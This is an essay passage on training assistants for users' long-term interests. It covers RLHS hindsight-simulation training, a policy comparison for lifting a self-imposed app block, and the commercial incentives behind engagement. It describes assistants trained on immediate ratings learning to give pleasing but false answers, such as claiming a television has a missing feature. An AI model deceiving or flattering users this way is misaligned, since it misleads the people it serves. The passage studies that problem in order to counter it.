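*RLHS* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang, Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues, offers a way to avoid the wait. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Ordinary training on human feedback asks people which reply they prefer, usually before they have seen its consequences. Their judgement then depends on what they expect to happen, and a misleading reply can raise their expectations. Hindsight training changes the order:

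1. A user explains what she needs, and the assistant replies.
2. A language model simulates what she does next and what follows from it.
3. An evaluator, which can also be a language model, sees the simulated outcome and then judges the reply.
4. Training makes the replies that receive better judgements more likely.

Suppose a customer wants a television with a feature that the one she is looking at lacks. She might rate a reply that falsely says it has the feature 5 out of 5 immediately, but only 1 after buying it and finding out. She might rate an honest reply that suggests a more expensive model 3 immediately and 4 later. Training on the immediate ratings favours the false reply, and training on the hindsight ratings favours the honest one.

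Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Assistants trained on immediate feedback tended to please users but serve their needs poorly. Those trained on hindsight feedback helped users achieve their goals more often, and people in a separate study were also more satisfied with them. The researchers argue that the method can work even when the assistant's own model simulates the outcome, because the evaluator no longer relies on a prediction that the reply may have distorted.

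The test cases are easier than most conflicts between long-term and short-term preferences. The customer was wrong about the television, and finding out corrected her mistake, but the woman on the sofa already knows she will be tired tomorrow. Showing an evaluator her tired morning gives her morning preference more influence, but doesn't prove that it should prevail. If the simulation ended at breakfast, it might also miss the pleasure of a late evening with a friend that she would remember for years. A developer would have to choose how far ahead to simulate, and the studies of regret suggest that this could change which choice seems better.

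Simulating a purchase is much easier than simulating a marriage or a career. If the simulator assumed that people always regret indulging, training would produce an assistant that encouraged too much restraint. Developers could check simulated regrets against those of real users who had agreed to answer questions months later, so that the simulation would save time without being the only evidence of what people come to regret.

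### A request to lift a block early

A developer also needs to decide what an assistant should do when a user changes her instructions. Suppose a woman with a report to finish asks her assistant at 9 a.m. to block social media until 6 p.m., then at 3 p.m. asks it to lift the block. She might make the same request because she is bored with the report, and likely to regret the interruption by evening, or because her sister is stranded at an airport and messaging her on Instagram.

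To compare the policies, suppose she would lose 10 units of benefit from a lapse, as judged at nine, and 30 from being kept locked out when she has a good reason. A ten-minute delay followed by a question stops half of her lapses, but she loses 3 units from it when her reason is good.

She could instead set terms in advance by telling the assistant at nine to lift the block at once for urgent family or work reasons, and otherwise to keep it until six. Suppose these terms cover four-fifths of her good reasons for lifting the block, and that in a fifth of her lapses she claims an exception that doesn't apply. The table gives the average loss under each policy.

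| Policy | Cost of a lapse | Cost when circumstances have changed | Average cost if 80% of requests are lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Hold to the earlier instruction | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Ask again after ten minutes | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Follow terms set in advance | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

With these invented numbers, holding to the earlier instruction is better than obeying the latest one only if more than 75% of her requests are lapses. If half are lapses, the average loss is 15 from holding and 5 from obeying. The advantage of setting terms depends on how well she foresees her good reasons. If her terms covered only half of them, the average loss would be 4.6, the same as with the delay.

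**Obeying the latest instruction** protects her from being locked out, but then the block does little more than make her type a sentence, which she may have to resist doing all afternoon. In the laboratory, some people wanted a temptation removed even though they expected to resist it, and a block that disappears on request doesn't remove it.

The better defence of this policy is that she can release herself from a promise she made to herself, and that by three she knows things she didn't know at nine. Respect for her autonomy is a weaker defence, because both instructions are hers and concern her own afternoon, and at nine she was deciding how much freedom to have at three.

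**Holding to the earlier instruction** prevents the lapse if she can't easily get around the block. If she can use another device, she may lose the afternoon anyway and stop trusting the assistant. If the block works, an inflexible assistant could keep her from her sister's messages for three hours. The charge of paternalism is weak if she explicitly asked for a firm lock, but stronger if she said only "block it until six" and thought of the block as a convenience. The assistant could settle this at nine, before she is trying to get back to the app, by taking a few seconds to ask whether she wants it to hold her to the plan if she changes her mind.

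**Asking after a delay** gives the urge a chance to pass and lets her reconsider without having to prove anything. The delay is a problem when a message is urgent, so she should be able to choose its length or skip it in an emergency. Kanwal and Tran point out that people's stated preferences depend on how someone asks for them, so the wording of the question can also influence her. "Are you sure you want to break your promise?" invites guilt, while "Shall I unblock it?" makes the earlier plan easy to forget. A neutral reminder that she had set the block until six, with a choice to keep or lift it, would influence her less.

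**Following terms set in advance** gives her more control because she decides which reasons should count. It also reduces the risk that the assistant will infer the wrong goal. If she said the block was for finishing the report, and she finishes it at half past two, the assistant can point this out and ask whether she still wants the block. If it had to infer the purpose from old conversations, it might assume she was trying to give up social media altogether. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes how OpenAI's rules guard against a similar problem. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but should make these assumptions visible so that she can correct them.

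Terms based on reasons also have a weakness, because the assistant usually can't tell whether a reason is true. It could check her messages and calendar, but reading them to catch her in a lie would be a serious intrusion for the sake of an uninterrupted afternoon. Accepting her word allows some lapses but protects her privacy, which seems better for a block that ends the same day.

An assistant's memory creates privacy problems even when the user wants help. Clubic cites OpenAI's example of a user who has told ChatGPT she is pregnant and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurant. The message should mention her dietary restrictions without revealing the pregnancy. Reminders about personal goals need similar care. If an assistant announced "you asked me to stop you using dating apps" while the user was sharing her screen, it could embarrass her far more than going back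 to the apps would.

OpenAI's rule for sweets is close to the policy of obeying the latest instruction. If the woman asked the assistant to open Instagram, it would presumably remind her of the block and ask whether she wanted an exception. If she asked it to lift the block, she would already be acknowledging her earlier instruction, so it might have no reason to ask. Mowshowitz objects that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making it considerably harder to override an earlier instruction.

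His objection is persuasive for short blocks on ordinary temptations. If she has clearly asked for a ten-minute delay, removing it on request at three defeats the purpose. But a developer can respect such requests without enforcing them all indefinitely. The block could end at six, emergency contacts could remain available, and a firmer lock could apply only if she had chosen it in advance. Lasting or dangerous restrictions would need a way out, because neither she nor the assistant can foresee every change in her life.

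Commercial incentives could make a company reluctant to offer even this much. Anderson and colleagues point out that a company that charges by usage or pursues retention gains from continued interaction, even when the user would benefit from less. A flat subscription weakens the incentive to prolong each conversation, since longer conversations cost the company more to run, but the company still needs the user to renew. A company might also get good publicity from an optional well-being mode while most people stayed on a default designed to keep them engaged.

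Companies don't always choose the reply that flatters users most. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 29 October change that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Asking an assistant to stop chatting with the user after eleven would test its company's priorities better than asking it to block Instagram, because the viewing time lost to an Instagram block belongs to Meta. The test would be whether the assistant follows that instruction as reliably as it blocks another company's app.
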